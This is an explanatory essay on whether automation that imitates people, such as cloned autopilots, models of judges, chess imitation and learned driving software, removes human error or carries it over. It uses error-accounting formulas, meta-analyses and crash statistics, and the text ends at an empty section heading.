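# Does automation that imitates people remove human error or move it?

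## Imitation, error and how to compare totals

Human-imitating automation is automation whose behaviour comes from records or rules of how people do a task. Engineers have built it for simulated aircraft, cement kilns and cars. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human input, also qualify because their training begins with text that people wrote. One common motive is to reduce mistakes. According to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Do Automated Vehicle Crash Avoidance Technologies Keep Us Safe?* (2019), driver errors such as inattention, speeding and misjudged gaps are the critical reason for about 94 percent of US traffic crashes, and eliminating them is the chief motive for automating cars.

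Software that drives like a person would not necessarily eliminate human errors. It may avoid the occasional slips of the people it imitates, but it may also reproduce their bad habits along with their skill. Even a good copy may leave someone with the job of watching it and stepping in, which people can do badly. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automating industrial processes could expand the problems with human operators. All of these effects can occur in one system at the same time, so we cannot tell whether harm goes up or down by showing that one of them is real. We need the net error, which compares all the harmful errors of person and machine together with those of the person working alone.

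### Random and systematic error

In a podcast from the University of Chicago, Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of the book *Noise*, used a bathroom scale to illustrate two kinds of error. A scale that reads five pounds too high every morning has a systematic error, or bias, which keeps going in the same direction. A scale that reads two pounds high on Monday and three pounds low on Tuesday has random error, or noise. Averaging a week of readings cancels much of the noise but doesn't reduce the bias.

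People make both random and systematic errors. A driver who brakes late once because a child shouted in the back seat has made a random error. Drivers who habitually follow too closely on the motorway are making a systematic one. The difference matters for any machine that learns from their logs, because one late stop is an outlier among thousands of ordinary ones, while close following appears throughout the logs with nothing to mark it as a mistake.

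### How far automation copies people

Most airliner autopilots follow control laws designed by engineers and do not imitate pilots. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains the principle for small aircraft. To turn to a heading of 270 degrees, the pilot sets that heading with a knob. The autopilot uses the current heading and bank angle to work out the direction and size of the turn, selects a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less, and drives the motors that move the control surfaces. *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners* (Baomar and Bentley, 2021) notes that airliner autopilots rely on hard-coded control models and PID controllers. A PID controller computes each correction from the current gap between the target and actual values, the accumulated gap, and how fast the gap is changing. Aviation is therefore a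 good source of evidence about supervision and handover, but offers very little about imitation.

Some controllers are based more directly on what people do. Engineers question or watch skilled operators and write down what they learn as rules. Cement-kiln controllers are the best-known example. The rules copy the operators selectively, because they include only what the operators could put into words and what the engineers decided to keep.

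Behavioural cloning learns a skill from a person's actions, without needing the person to describe it. A recorder logs each action together with the situation that prompted it, and a learning program produces rules that reproduce the behaviour, according to *Behavioural Cloning*, a page from the University of New South Wales. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues used this method to derive an autopilot for a flight simulator in *Learning to Fly* (1992), and Baomar and Bentley later trained small neural networks on an experienced captain's simulated flights. The method is heavily used today. Park and Levine call it a foundational technique for large-scale robot control in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026). According to *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, most end-to-end driving systems, which go from sensor data directly to the motion of the car, learn by imitating human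 driving logs.

One might expect a clone to err about as often as the person it copies. It can easily do worse, and the mathematics shows why. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, sets the problem out formally. The training data are pairs of an observation and an expert's action (throttle, brake and steering, 20 times a second), and training minimises the average gap between the clone's action and the expert's in situations that the expert encountered. Once the clone is driving, its own actions determine which situations come next. Suppose that it makes a mistake with a small probability ε at each of T steps, and that in the worst case a mistake ruins every step that remains. A mistake at the first step then costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected damage adds up to roughly εT²/2. This is the reasoning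 behind the standard bound:

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + O(T²ε)

Doubling the length of the drive can quadruple the worst-case excess. The actual excess may be smaller, since many mistakes on a real road are recoverable. But close agreement with the expert in recorded situations does not by itself show that the clone can drive.

More data does not reliably reduce a clone's errors either. Park and Levine trained clones on simulated robot tasks, using scripted demonstrations that mimic the properties of human ones. In one comparison, clones trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than clones trained on 10,000 from the same source. They tested several explanations and settled on none. Someone therefore has to run a clone and count its errors, because nobody can infer its error rate from the skill of its teacher or the number of demonstrations.

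*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), one of several recent works that list the limits of pure imitation, states that the method can pass on inaccuracies in the demonstrations and cannot find strategies beyond them. Many developers therefore add reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the system acts, usually in simulation, and a scoring rule rewards or penalises the results. Training then shifts the system towards whatever scored well, whether or not a person would have done it.

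The imitation objectives for the driving model in *Apollo World* (2026) do not directly penalise collisions, so a later training stage does, on runs that the model itself generates. Imitation terms stay in the training objective, however, and the scoring rule penalises departures from the recorded motion. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, argue that this sequence often reaches a performance ceiling because the final system still depends on the imitation it started from.

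*Improving While Deployed* (2026) shows how much the later stages can matter. It used recordings of people taking over from a driving system. The original system succeeded in 70.87 percent of the difficult test scenarios. Copying the human takeovers directly raised that to 75.30 percent, and refining them before learning from them raised it to 81.60 percent. The human corrections were useful, but imperfect enough that copying them directly missed a good part of the benefit.

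DriveZero is at the far end of the scale, outside human-imitating automation altogether. Its driving policy starts from random settings and learns only by reinforcement, with human logs supplying just the scenes and destinations. On one standard benchmark it scored 95.3, against 94.8 for the human driver. The result shows that good driving behaviour need not come from copying anyone, though the benchmark does not measure crash rates. Commercial vehicles can also mix methods. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a separate safety layer that checks every path its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws.

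### Supervision, handover and the driving levels

People usually supervise automatic systems, however those systems were made. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when it needs correcting, and judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding form it describes is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Supervisors have a harder task when they must detect errors in a system that is still running and has raised no alarm.

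In road driving, the usual vocabulary for who does what comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels:

- **Level 0:** the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the system either steers or controls speed.
- **Level 2:** the system does both, and the driver must watch constantly. Driver assistance, below, means this level.
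- **Level 3:** the system drives in certain conditions and asks the person to take over when it cannot continue.
- **Level 4:** the system drives in certain conditions and never relies on a person to take over.
- **Level 5:** the system drives in all conditions.

The most important boundary for responsibility is between Levels 2 and 3. According to a chart from SAE (2021), a person who uses features at Level 2 or below is still the driver, even while the car works the pedals. Levels 3 and 4 differ largely in fallback. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a Level 3 system gives an inattentive driver some time to prepare to take over, while a Level 4 system has to manage without a driver. An earlier summary table, SAE's *Automated Driving*, calls the prompt to take over a "request to intervene".

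These levels describe the role the design assigns to the person, which may differ from what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between the clarity the scheme offers and what its users understand, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose. The scheme is adequate for comparing errors, as long as we remember that the person who should be supervising at Level 2 may not be doing so.

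### A yardstick for the total

Suppose a person working alone makes a harmful error on a given task with probability p, and the system makes one with probability q. A supervisor watches the system and misses a share m of its errors, counting errors caught too late as missed. Supervision can also cause errors, so let n be the probability that supervision or handover spoils a task the system had right.

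The n term is easy to forget, but there are real examples of it. The FAA chapter tells pilots not to "help" an engaged autopilot with the controls, because this has sometimes caused the autopilot to sense adverse conditions that were not there and adjust the aircraft's trim to its limit. More than a few such events ended in a total loss of control and a crash. Gaube and colleagues also note that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases into AI systems' work.

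A supervised task can thus go wrong by two routes. Either the system errs and the supervisor misses it, with probability qm, or the system is right and the supervision spoils the result, with probability (1 − q)n. The two cannot happen on the same task, so they add:

**supervised total = qm + (1 − q)n, to be compared with p**

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed this kind of accounting for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method compares the misses and false alarms of each, taking into account the cost of each outcome and the prior probability of a failure.

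In an invented example of the formula, the person errs once in 1,000 tasks (p = 0.001), and supervision spoils one good result in 10,000 (n = 0.0001).

| System's error rate (q) | Share the supervisor misses (m) | Supervised total | Person alone (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | about 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 0.3 | about 0.0016 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | about 0.0002 | 0.001 |

The system in the first two rows errs five times as often as the person. The pair still does better than the person alone when the supervisor is attentive, but worse when the supervisor is less attentive. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 18 percent. The system in the last row errs a tenth as often as the person, so the total would stay well below p even if the supervisor caught none of its errors.

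This asymmetry does not depend on the invented numbers. Because m cannot exceed 1, the first route contributes at most q. A system that errs less than the person can therefore raise the total only through new errors of supervision and handover. In the last row, n would have to grow about ninefold before the person alone made fewer errors. A system that errs more than the person relies on its supervisor to catch enough of its errors, so whether it should be in use at all depends on whether people can stay alert.

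The miss rate, m, may also change when the system improves. Suppose engineers halve q from 0.005 to 0.0025, and the supervisor, seeing fewer errors, relaxes until m rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The total rises from about 0.0006 to about 0.00085, even though the machine is better. Whether people relax that much is an empirical question, but if they did, an evaluation that tests only the machine would show only an improvement.

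Whether supervised automation counts as an improvement depends on what its total error is compared with. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This does not prove that supervised automation increases error. In the last row of the table, the supervised system errs twice as often as it would without a supervisor but only a fifth as often as the person, so it would be a failure by the survey's standard and a large improvement by the standard of net error. The survey also found gains from combining the two where the AI did not outperform people, which is where, according to the formula, a good supervisor can contribute the most.

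Finally, errors differ in how much harm they do, and an error rate per task doesn't account for the number of tasks. The Washington review reports an estimate that five crash-prevention technologies could have prevented or mitigated about 2.7 million US crashes in 2016 if every vehicle had carried them. The estimated reductions were smaller for more severe crashes, so a plain count of crashes would overstate the benefit in lives. Increased use can also outweigh a lower error rate. At the rates in the first row, a million tasks produce about 600 errors instead of 1,000, but if the system's convenience leads people to take on two million tasks, the total rises to about 1,200.

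## The view that copying people removes their errors

The best argument for copying people is that much of their error is random. A program that has learned a person's usual method applies it the same way every time. If nothing else changes, the copy's error rate, q, is only the systematic part of the person's error rate, p, so the copy makes fewer errors than the person even before a supervisor catches any.

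### Models of judges

The idea is older than behavioural cloning. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tried it on people who make predictions from a fixed list of facts, such as an admissions tutor who predicts students' grades from their test scores, earlier grades and references. The psychologist records many of the tutor's predictions and fits them with a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the facts, or cues. The model purely imitates the tutor, because its weights are chosen to best reproduce the tutor's predictions, without using the students' actual grades. Researchers call replacing the person with such a model "judgmental bootstrapping".

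To see why the copy might beat the original, we need the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats the judgement and the true outcome as two separate functions of the same cues. Fit one linear model to the judge's predictions and another to the outcomes. The judge's accuracy, r, is the correlation between predictions and outcomes (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation), and it splits into parts:

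r = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- Re is the predictability of the task: how closely the outcomes follow the best linear model of them.
- Rs is the judge's consistency: how closely the judge's predictions follow the linear model of the judge.
- G is matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues as the outcomes require.
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge picks up something real that the linear models miss, such as a fact that is not on the list or a telling combination of cues.

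If a model of the judge replaces the judge, Rs becomes 1 because the model predicts its own output perfectly. The square root is then zero, so the C term disappears and the model's accuracy is G·Re.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities from 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' mean accuracy was 0.55 and that of their models was 0.64. Mean G was 0.81, mean Rs 0.80, mean Re 0.79 and mean C 0.05. Putting these averages into the equation, along with the separate averages for novices and experts, shows where accuracy is lost:

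| Judges | Best linear model (Re) | Model of the judge (G·Re) | After inconsistency (G·Re·Rs) | With private knowledge (full equation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Novices | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Experts | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

(The top row ends at 0.53 instead of 0.55 because the product of several averages differs a little from the average of the products.)

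Across all judges, inconsistency lowers accuracy by 0.13, and a model of the judge recovers all of that loss. The model also loses about 0.02 because it lacks the judge's private knowledge. It remains 0.15 less accurate than the best linear model because it keeps the judge's systematic error of giving the cues the wrong weights.

The rows for novices and experts suggest that copying helps most where the person is least skilled. Models of novices score about 0.13 higher than the novices themselves. Models of experts gain only about 0.02, because experts make up for most of what they lose through inconsistency with knowledge that the model doesn't capture (their mean C was 0.17, against 0.03 for novices). The experts also worked on less predictable tasks, so the rows don't show which group judges better. Karelaia and Hogarth found that predictable outcomes, inconsistent judges and cues supplied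 to the judge also favour the model. The model's lead shrank when judges had to find the cue values themselves, as pilots and drivers do all the time.

There are several reasons to treat the 0.64 with some care. Rs measures departures from a linear rule, so a judge who consistently follows a non-linear rule looks inconsistent. Many laboratory papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases, which may understate private knowledge. They also point out that a proper test of a judge's model needs new cases, which G·Re doesn't provide. Finally, a correlation doesn't detect constant bias. If a tutor overrates every applicant by half a grade, r stays the same, and the model of that tutor will overrate every applicant too.

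A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found a gain of about the same size. It included only tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies in which judges received feedback or had a chance to learn. Models were more accurate than judges in 42 of the 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, close to what the lens model equation gives above.

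Results vary widely around the average. When students estimated runners' marathon times, models of the students outperformed them by 0.16 to 0.24. When four forecasters predicted temperature and rain, their models did no better than they did. In one study, people estimating IQ from the Rorschach inkblot test outperformed their models by 0.14 to 0.19.

Kaufmann and Wittmann then corrected for measurement error and other statistical artefacts in a smaller set of 44 tasks, and the estimated gain rose to 0.23. Experts now gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17), reversing the earlier order. They were already ahead in the uncorrected figures for the same 44 tasks, so the correction alone can't explain the reversal, and we should not rely heavily on either ranking. The earlier estimate of 0.07 is the better guide to what an organisation would observe if it replaced its judges with models,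 because real outcomes are measured with error.

### Whether imitation deserves the credit

The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first explained the success of these models much as the lens model suggests. Judges follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and the model extracts the principles and leaves out the headaches and the boredom. Then Dawes tried something that had seemed absurd. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports what happened when an assistant built linear models with random weights. People had settled in advance whether each cue should count for or against, but the size of each weight came from a random draw. The assistant built 10,000 such models for each task. These are the average correlations with the true outcome:

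| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

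Random weights beat the models of the judges in three of the five rows and on average. Equal weights beat both in every row. Dawes admitted that the earlier explanation had been wrong, and proposed that linear models do well because their accuracy barely depends on the exact weights. For example, if a single cue correlates 0.71 with the outcome, misjudging that correlation by as much as 0.3 raises the mean squared error of prediction by only about a fifth.

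This is a serious objection to the claim that a copy distils a person's expertise. All linear models built on the same cues have the same Re, so comparing them means comparing G, and on these tasks the experts' weights gave no better a G than random weights did. But the objection does little to weaken the claim about inconsistency, because a model with random weights is also perfectly consistent, and on average it did at least as well as the judges in every row. People contributed the choice of cues and the direction in which each one counts, which a person or formula then had to apply consistently.

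Copying a person makes most sense where nobody has data on true outcomes. Where researchers have a reasonable sample of them, Dawes recommends fitting the model to those outcomes and ignoring the judge. On the psychiatric task, this raised the correlation to 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the models of the judges.

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, had that situation in mind. They asked 1,440 online participants in the United States, none chosen for expertise, to estimate the average high temperature for each month in three cities: one in the US, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Half could look at the temperature curve of a US city of their choice. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city and checked whether the curve was closer to the truth than the estimates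 were.

The improvement was 0.75°F for people working unaided and 0.63°F for those with a US curve to look at, about 5 percent of their original average errors of 16.1°F and 12.7°F. It was largest for southern cities, and there was no clear effect for US ones. Averaging the estimates for the months on either side worked about as well.

The fitted curves were not straight lines, so the gain does not depend on a linear model. Smoothing of almost any kind removes some random error, but it can do little about systematic error. Someone who believes that July is hot in Sydney will draw a smooth curve that wrongly peaks in July, and a model of that person's estimates will repeat the mistake.

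### Learning to fly from logs

Models of judges copy a single number at a time. In the 1992 experiment *Learning to Fly*, Sammut and colleagues tried to copy a continuous skill. According to *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned back to the left, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. Whenever they moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator logged the action and the aircraft's speed, position and attitude.

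The log paired each action with the aircraft's state a moment earlier, because people take at least a second to respond to something sudden. The delay was an estimate, since nobody could know exactly what a pilot had been responding to. One flight could produce up to 1,000 actions, and the whole set contained about 90,000.

A learning program then turned the logs into decision trees, which are nested if-then tests. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each of the three people, since people can fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot might hold altitude with the throttle, while another keeps adjusting the pitch. They also split the flight into seven stages and grew four trees for each stage, one each for the elevators, the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps.

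Some of the resulting rules were very simple. One pilot's elevator rule for take-off amounted to pulling the nose up once the aircraft was moving, then levelling the stick when the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon. Because the autopilot reproduced the human delay, the nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot had achieved.

The logs were full of spurious actions because pilots were inconsistent and had to make corrections when their attention slipped. A decision tree trained on such data grows branches that fit only a few stray actions, and pruning removes them. The researchers pruned more and more until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest tree that still worked. The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly, apparently because pruning had removed the effects of the stray actions. Bain and Sammut call this the "clean-up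 effect". Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had already seen it in 1990.

This is the same effect as in the judges' models, but in physical control rather than prediction. Other steps besides pruning probably contributed to it. The autopilot set each control to the average of its recent outputs to make the controls change smoothly. The researchers had also filtered small stick movements out of the logs before training, and they wrote the code that decided when each stage of the flight began. The method did not always produce compact rules. The rules for the landing stage took up 8,542 lines of code and were learned from 8,428 examples.

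The experiment also produced a thrust rule with cause and effect reversed. This can easily happen because logs record which conditions occur together, but not which one caused the other. If pilots always climb at full throttle, for example, a learning program could produce a rule that opens the throttle because the aircraft is climbing, even though the open throttle causes the climb. The rule would work as long as the flight went as usual. Copying introduces this kind of error, since the pilot need not have been confused.

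Clones had worse trouble in situations outside the range of the recorded flights, where they could fail entirely. Bain and Sammut attributed this to the clones' if-then rules, which link situations directly to actions and contain no goals. A pilot who ends up well off course still knows that the aim is to reach the runway and can look for another way there, whereas a clone has only its rules. Training with added disturbances made clones only somewhat more robust.

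A smooth flight can still be inaccurate, so it helps to score flights for accuracy. In *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) asked 25 amateurs to perform three aerobatic manoeuvres in a flight simulator and collected more than 150 examples of each. They scored every example on measures such as drift in heading and how far the loop strayed from a circle. They then trained neural networks on all the examples, or on only the best 90, 75 or 60 percent, and scored five flights by each network.

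Some of the clones outperformed the people they learned from. In a Split-S, the aircraft rolls upside down and then dives through half a loop. The clone trained on the best 90 percent of examples flew this manoeuvre five times, and four of those flights ranked with the best quarter of the human ones. For the other two manoeuvres, training on the best 75 percent worked best. Stricter selection caused problems. One clone trained on the best 60 percent would start its manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots, although 140 was enough.

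Selecting which flights to copy helps, but it relies on a judgement about what good flying is, which imitation alone doesn't include. Freitas and colleagues used their error measures to choose the flights, so their clones benefited from that judgement as well as from the pilots' behaviour. Sammut and colleagues used only the pilots' logs and a check that the aircraft still flew.

### Learning from many people at once

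Sammut and colleagues kept the data from their three pilots separate. Most large models today instead learn from thousands or millions of people together. This provides another way to remove random error, because different people tend to make mistakes in different places.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a chess model trained to imitate people can play better than they do. They trained models to predict the next move in Lichess games, and limited each model to players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The models saw only moves and results, and were not told the rules or which moves were good.

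The effect depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves as often as the players did. In that case it cannot beat the best of them, and the proof is short. Suppose that k players contribute equally and all face the same positions. A perfect imitation plays each move with the average of their probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores:

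score of the copy = (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₖ) / k ≤ score of the best player

A model that plays at the average level of the players it copies can't outperform the best of them. Near a temperature of zero, though, the model almost always plays its most probable move, which works like a vote among the players and can produce better play than any of them. In an invented example, 40 percent of players find the right move in a position, and the other 60 percent split evenly among six blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the right move 40 percent of the time. Near zero, it finds the right move almost every time, because only 10 percent of players choose each blunder.

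In the chess experiment, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weaker players tend to lose, by playing reasonably and then making one bad mistake.

In the same experiment, the method stopped working at a higher rating limit. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose. Their explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random slips added, whereas a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. A vote removes the slips but leaves the gaps in the players' knowledge. They add that removing noise in this way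 is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

Voting can also do harm. If the 60 percent in the invented example all made the same blunder, the copy would make it 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost always at a temperature near zero. Voting removes scattered errors but makes a common error nearly universal, so whether it helps depends on whether people's mistakes are independent.

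Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model could outperform its sources. They trained language models on text from simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, each holding some true beliefs and some false ones. When the experts' mistakes were independent, the vote among 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts let the model answer more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

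A model can sometimes also combine what different experts know. Suppose one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born. Neither can say where the company's founder was born, but a model trained on both might. This was much harder, and the models answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, against 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on which facts appear together. When Abreu and colleagues had the model write out the intermediate fact first, the figure rose above 60 percent.

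For mistakes that many people share, Abreu and colleagues point to specialisation. If lawyers write most of what there is to read about law, a model that imitates the typical text on a legal question is mostly imitating lawyers, and the misconceptions of everyone else carry little weight. For two experts, a and b, they prove that the model can beat both only if

average over questions of (score of a − score of b) × (share of a − share of b) > 0

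Here "share" is the proportion of the training text on a given question that each expert wrote. The condition requires people to say more about the things they are good at. In simulations with enough experts who did this, the models came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know. A driving log does not naturally meet this condition, since bad drivers can record as many miles as good ones.

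## The view that a copy keeps human errors

Suppose drivers on a motorway should stay two seconds behind the car in front, but most stay about one second behind. A copy trained on all of them will average out the moment-to-moment variation in their gaps, so it will keep a steadier gap than any of them does, but it will still follow about one second behind. A model of a judge has the same limit, which the G term of the lens model measures.

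If most harmful human error is systematic, the copy's error rate, q, stays close to the person's, p, however smoothly the copy performs. Studying road crashes is one way to find out how much harmful error is systematic.

### What the 94 percent figure means

The claim that human error accounts for 94 percent of crashes comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a short statistical summary by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. This was often the last failure in a longer chain. They assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in about 2 percent, and to the road or weather in about 2 percent. They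 could not determine it in the rest.

Among the crashes for which NHTSA assigned the critical reason to the driver, 41 percent involved recognition errors such as inattention. Another 33 percent involved decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap, and 11 percent involved poor control of the car. NHTSA warned readers not to read the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

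A case from the survey shows why. Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes it in her talk *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (2022). On a wet morning, a car going downhill near the speed limit hit standing water on a curve, slid across the opposite lane and struck a utility pole. Its rear tyres had no tread left. The investigators named the tyres as the critical reason, so the crash belongs to the 2 percent assigned to vehicles. But they also noted that the driver was going too fast for the conditions. Assigning a crash to the driver can likewise hide the role of worn tyres or a badly designed road.

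The figure therefore doesn't show that 94 percent of crashes would disappear if machines did the driving, though officials often used it as if it did. According to TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, the US transportation department and state agencies recast the finding as a claim that 94 percent of serious crashes happen "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the federal board that investigates transport accidents, objected publicly in January 2022. Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) reports that NHTSA removed the figure from its materials days later.

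### Crashes that a humanlike car would still have

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used the same survey to ask a more useful question: which crashes would remain if every car drove itself but made the choices people make?

The researchers sampled 5,471 police-reported crashes, weighted to represent about 2.19 million across the country. In every crash, someone had called emergency medical services and at least one vehicle needed towing. The survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, so it probably underrepresents drunk and sleepy drivers. The researchers sorted all the driver-related factors in each crash into five categories instead of settling on one critical reason. The examples below come from IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020).

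| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | distraction, blocked view, hazard recognised too late | 23% had only this factor |
| Incapacitation | alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | wrong speed for the conditions, aggressive driving, following too closely | 41%* |
| Execution and performance | wrong or inadequate evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23%* |
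| Predicting | misjudged gap or speed, wrong guess about another road user | 17%* |

(*Crashes left after removing those in the first two rows. The starred figures overlap because one crash can have several factors.)

Mueller and colleagues assumed that a self-driving car would perceive the road better than a person and would never be drunk, ill or asleep. Such a car would prevent the 33 percent of crashes in the first two rows, but the other 67 percent could remain. Speeding played a part in 23 percent of all crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15 percent.

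The 33 percent figure is too high in one respect, because it requires perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. It may be too low in another, because a crash in which the driver was both distracted and speeding counts among the 67 percent that could remain, although an automated car travelling just as fast might have braked in time. The 67 percent also includes some crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as those that began with a blowout.

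The planning and deciding row matters most for the question of imitation. Speeding is usually a choice, and many drivers make it every day, so driving logs contain many examples of it.

PAVE (2020), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and academic institutions that promotes public understanding of automated vehicles, replied on the day IIHS announced the findings. It pointed out that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. By adding the crashes this would prevent to those that better perception and sobriety would prevent, PAVE reached an estimate of 72 percent of crashes. Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* quotes a longer reply, in which PAVE compared the study's premise to saying that "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". PAVE also claimed that automated vehicles have a huge advantage over people in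 execution.

PAVE's 72 percent is probably too high as a reading of this study. Some drivers were speeding and making an illegal manoeuvre in the same crash, so adding the two shares can count a crash twice. Some of these crashes also involved a misjudged gap or a bad swerve, and might have happened even at a legal speed.

But PAVE is right that a self-driving car need not copy people's choices, and Mueller and colleagues do not disagree. Their 67 percent figure applies to cars that make errors like those of human drivers. A car that keeps to the speed limit because an engineer wrote the limit into its software does not copy the human habit of speeding. Waymo's cars, which have a safety layer of this kind, had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in later IIHS research, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often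 Than Human Drivers* (2026).

### How driving software learns from drivers

Since the IIHS study, some developers have replaced hand-written driving rules with learned behaviour. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to a single neural network in 2024, first for city driving and then, at the end of September, for highways. Wayve, a British company, sells a similar system to carmakers including Nissan, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

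In a network of this kind, training adjusts every stage together, from processing camera images to controlling the steering and brakes. Teslarati reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, says this lets the car learn subtle value judgements from real driving. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* includes the example of deciding whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Few engineers would want to write a rule for that. Elluswamy concluded that cars trained on people's driving pick up values "aligned with what humans value."

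The IIHS figures suggest a difficulty with this. Drivers value arriving sooner, and crashes that involve planning and deciding partly reflect that preference. A network that learns from drivers when it is reasonable to cross a line may also learn when they usually speed. Sumability's *Tesla's AI Drives Itself With Neural Network Learned from Millions of Human Drivers*, a second-hand summary, reports that human drivers often fudge the rules and that version 12 of Tesla's software replicates this. It also reports that engineers judged the network by how many miles it drove without a human intervening. That measure would do little to correct a shared habit, because a driver who normally speeds is unlikely to take over from a car that does the same.

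A traffic violation is evidence of inherited error only if the car learned the behaviour. Until late September 2024, Tesla's highway software followed rules that programmers had written, so any traffic violation there more likely came from a programmer's decision. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. IIHS uses the crash to illustrate errors of prediction and execution, since the system failed to predict that she would cross and then failed to take the right evasive action. Those errors resemble human ones, but that doesn't show that the software got them from people. PAVE considered the crash an outlier.

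### Small deviations that grow

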